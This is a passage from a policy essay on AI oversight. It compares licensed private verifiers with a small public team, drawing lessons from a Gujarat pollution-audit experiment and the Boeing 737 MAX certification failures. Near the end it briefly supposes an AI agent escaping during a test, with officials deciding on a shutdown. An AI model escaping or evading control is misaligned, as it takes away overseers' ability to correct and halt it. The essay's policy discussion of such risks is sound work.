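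Auditors who worked under both systems during the experiment reported more honestly under the new one, though they had the skills to measure pollution all along. This is strong evidence that an expert's incentives can matter as much as competence. A licence that tests only competence would not have solved the problem.

The researchers made the changes together, so the experiment doesn't show which one mattered most. The result is also harder to apply to AI. An engineer can repeat a measurement at a chimney and compare the two numbers, and an official can repeat a hacking test in a similar way, but two honest experts might still disagree about whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks.

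The new payment system, however, would be fairly easy to copy. With five developers and three licensed verifiers, the Commerce Department could assign a verifier to each developer, rotate the verifiers every few years and pay them from a levy. The FRONTIER Act instead lets each developer choose its verifier, although the Under Secretary would write rules on conflicts of interest.

### What went wrong with the 737 MAX?

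The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long delegated part of its aircraft certification work to manufacturers' employees, who know the design. The FAA could not easily hire enough engineers to replace them. By the time Boeing developed the 737 MAX, it was selecting these employees itself, and they did much of the work of showing that the aircraft met the rules. A few dozen FAA officials oversaw a Boeing unit of about 1,500 people.

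The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push its nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered MCAS before two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) found serious failures at both Boeing and the FAA.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds if the software activated by mistake. In one of its own simulator tests, a pilot took more than ten seconds and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. According to the committee, at least four of the employees who were supposed to represent the FAA's interests knew of this test, but none told the agency. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents reported feeling undue pressure.

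These employees had the inside knowledge that an outside regulator lacks, but they depended on Boeing for their pay and careers. Outside evaluators at an AI developer would be somewhat more independent because they work for another organisation. Their position would be closer to that of Boeing's employees if the developer could choose, pay and dismiss them.

The FAA also understood the software too poorly to see that it needed a closer look. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, and key FAA officials didn't learn of the change. AI developers modify their models much more often, so a regulator that relied on delegated checks would need to hear about significant changes as they happened.

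Congress kept delegation after the crashes, but a December 2020 law requires the FAA to approve the individuals a manufacturer selects and forbids the manufacturer to interfere with their work. Legislators evidently thought the agency still needed the company's experts.

### Could a small public team be enough?

The argument for a small team is that it doesn't have to do every test itself. It can choose or license the checkers, tell them what to examine, and repeat some of their work without warning. In Gujarat, engineers repeated only a fifth of the measurements, but auditors became more honest overall because they couldn't tell which ones would be repeated. If a verifier hid five bad results and officials had a 20% chance of rechecking each, they would have a 67% chance of rechecking at least one.

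This would still cost more than the United States spends now. If a thorough assessment costs $5 million and each of five developers has two a year, repeating a fifth of that work would cost $10 million, leaving CAISI nothing for salaries, research or work on classified dangers.

The 737 MAX is the main evidence against relying on a small team. The FAA had decades of experience and detailed technical rules, but failed to examine the part of the aircraft that mattered most. Officials who only read other people's reports may also lose the ability to judge them. To keep their skills, they would need to run some complete tests themselves, as American road-safety officials do when they crash-test cars and publish the results.

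Licensing won't quickly increase the number of experts either. Verifiers, government agencies and developers all want to hire the same people, and the developers can pay the most. If verifying each of five developers took 20 specialists, verifiers would need 100 in total, about as many technical staff as the British institute had in 2025. The FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether there were enough verifiers and how independent they were.

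A public team may also need to act when no private verifier is available or willing. If an AI agent escaped during a test, officials might have only hours to decide whether to order a shutdown, and the developer's usual verifier could be reluctant to admit that its last report had missed the danger. A few public specialists who already knew the company's systems would be more useful than a large contract that took weeks to arrange.

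Public employees don't need a developer's business, but they may still lack independence because their superiors may want good news about a national industry or have a political quarrel with one company. Officials could reduce this problem by publishing their methods and results, so that outside experts could question findings that didn't fit the evidence. In August 2026, members of Congress began asking why CAISSI had stopped publishing this information.
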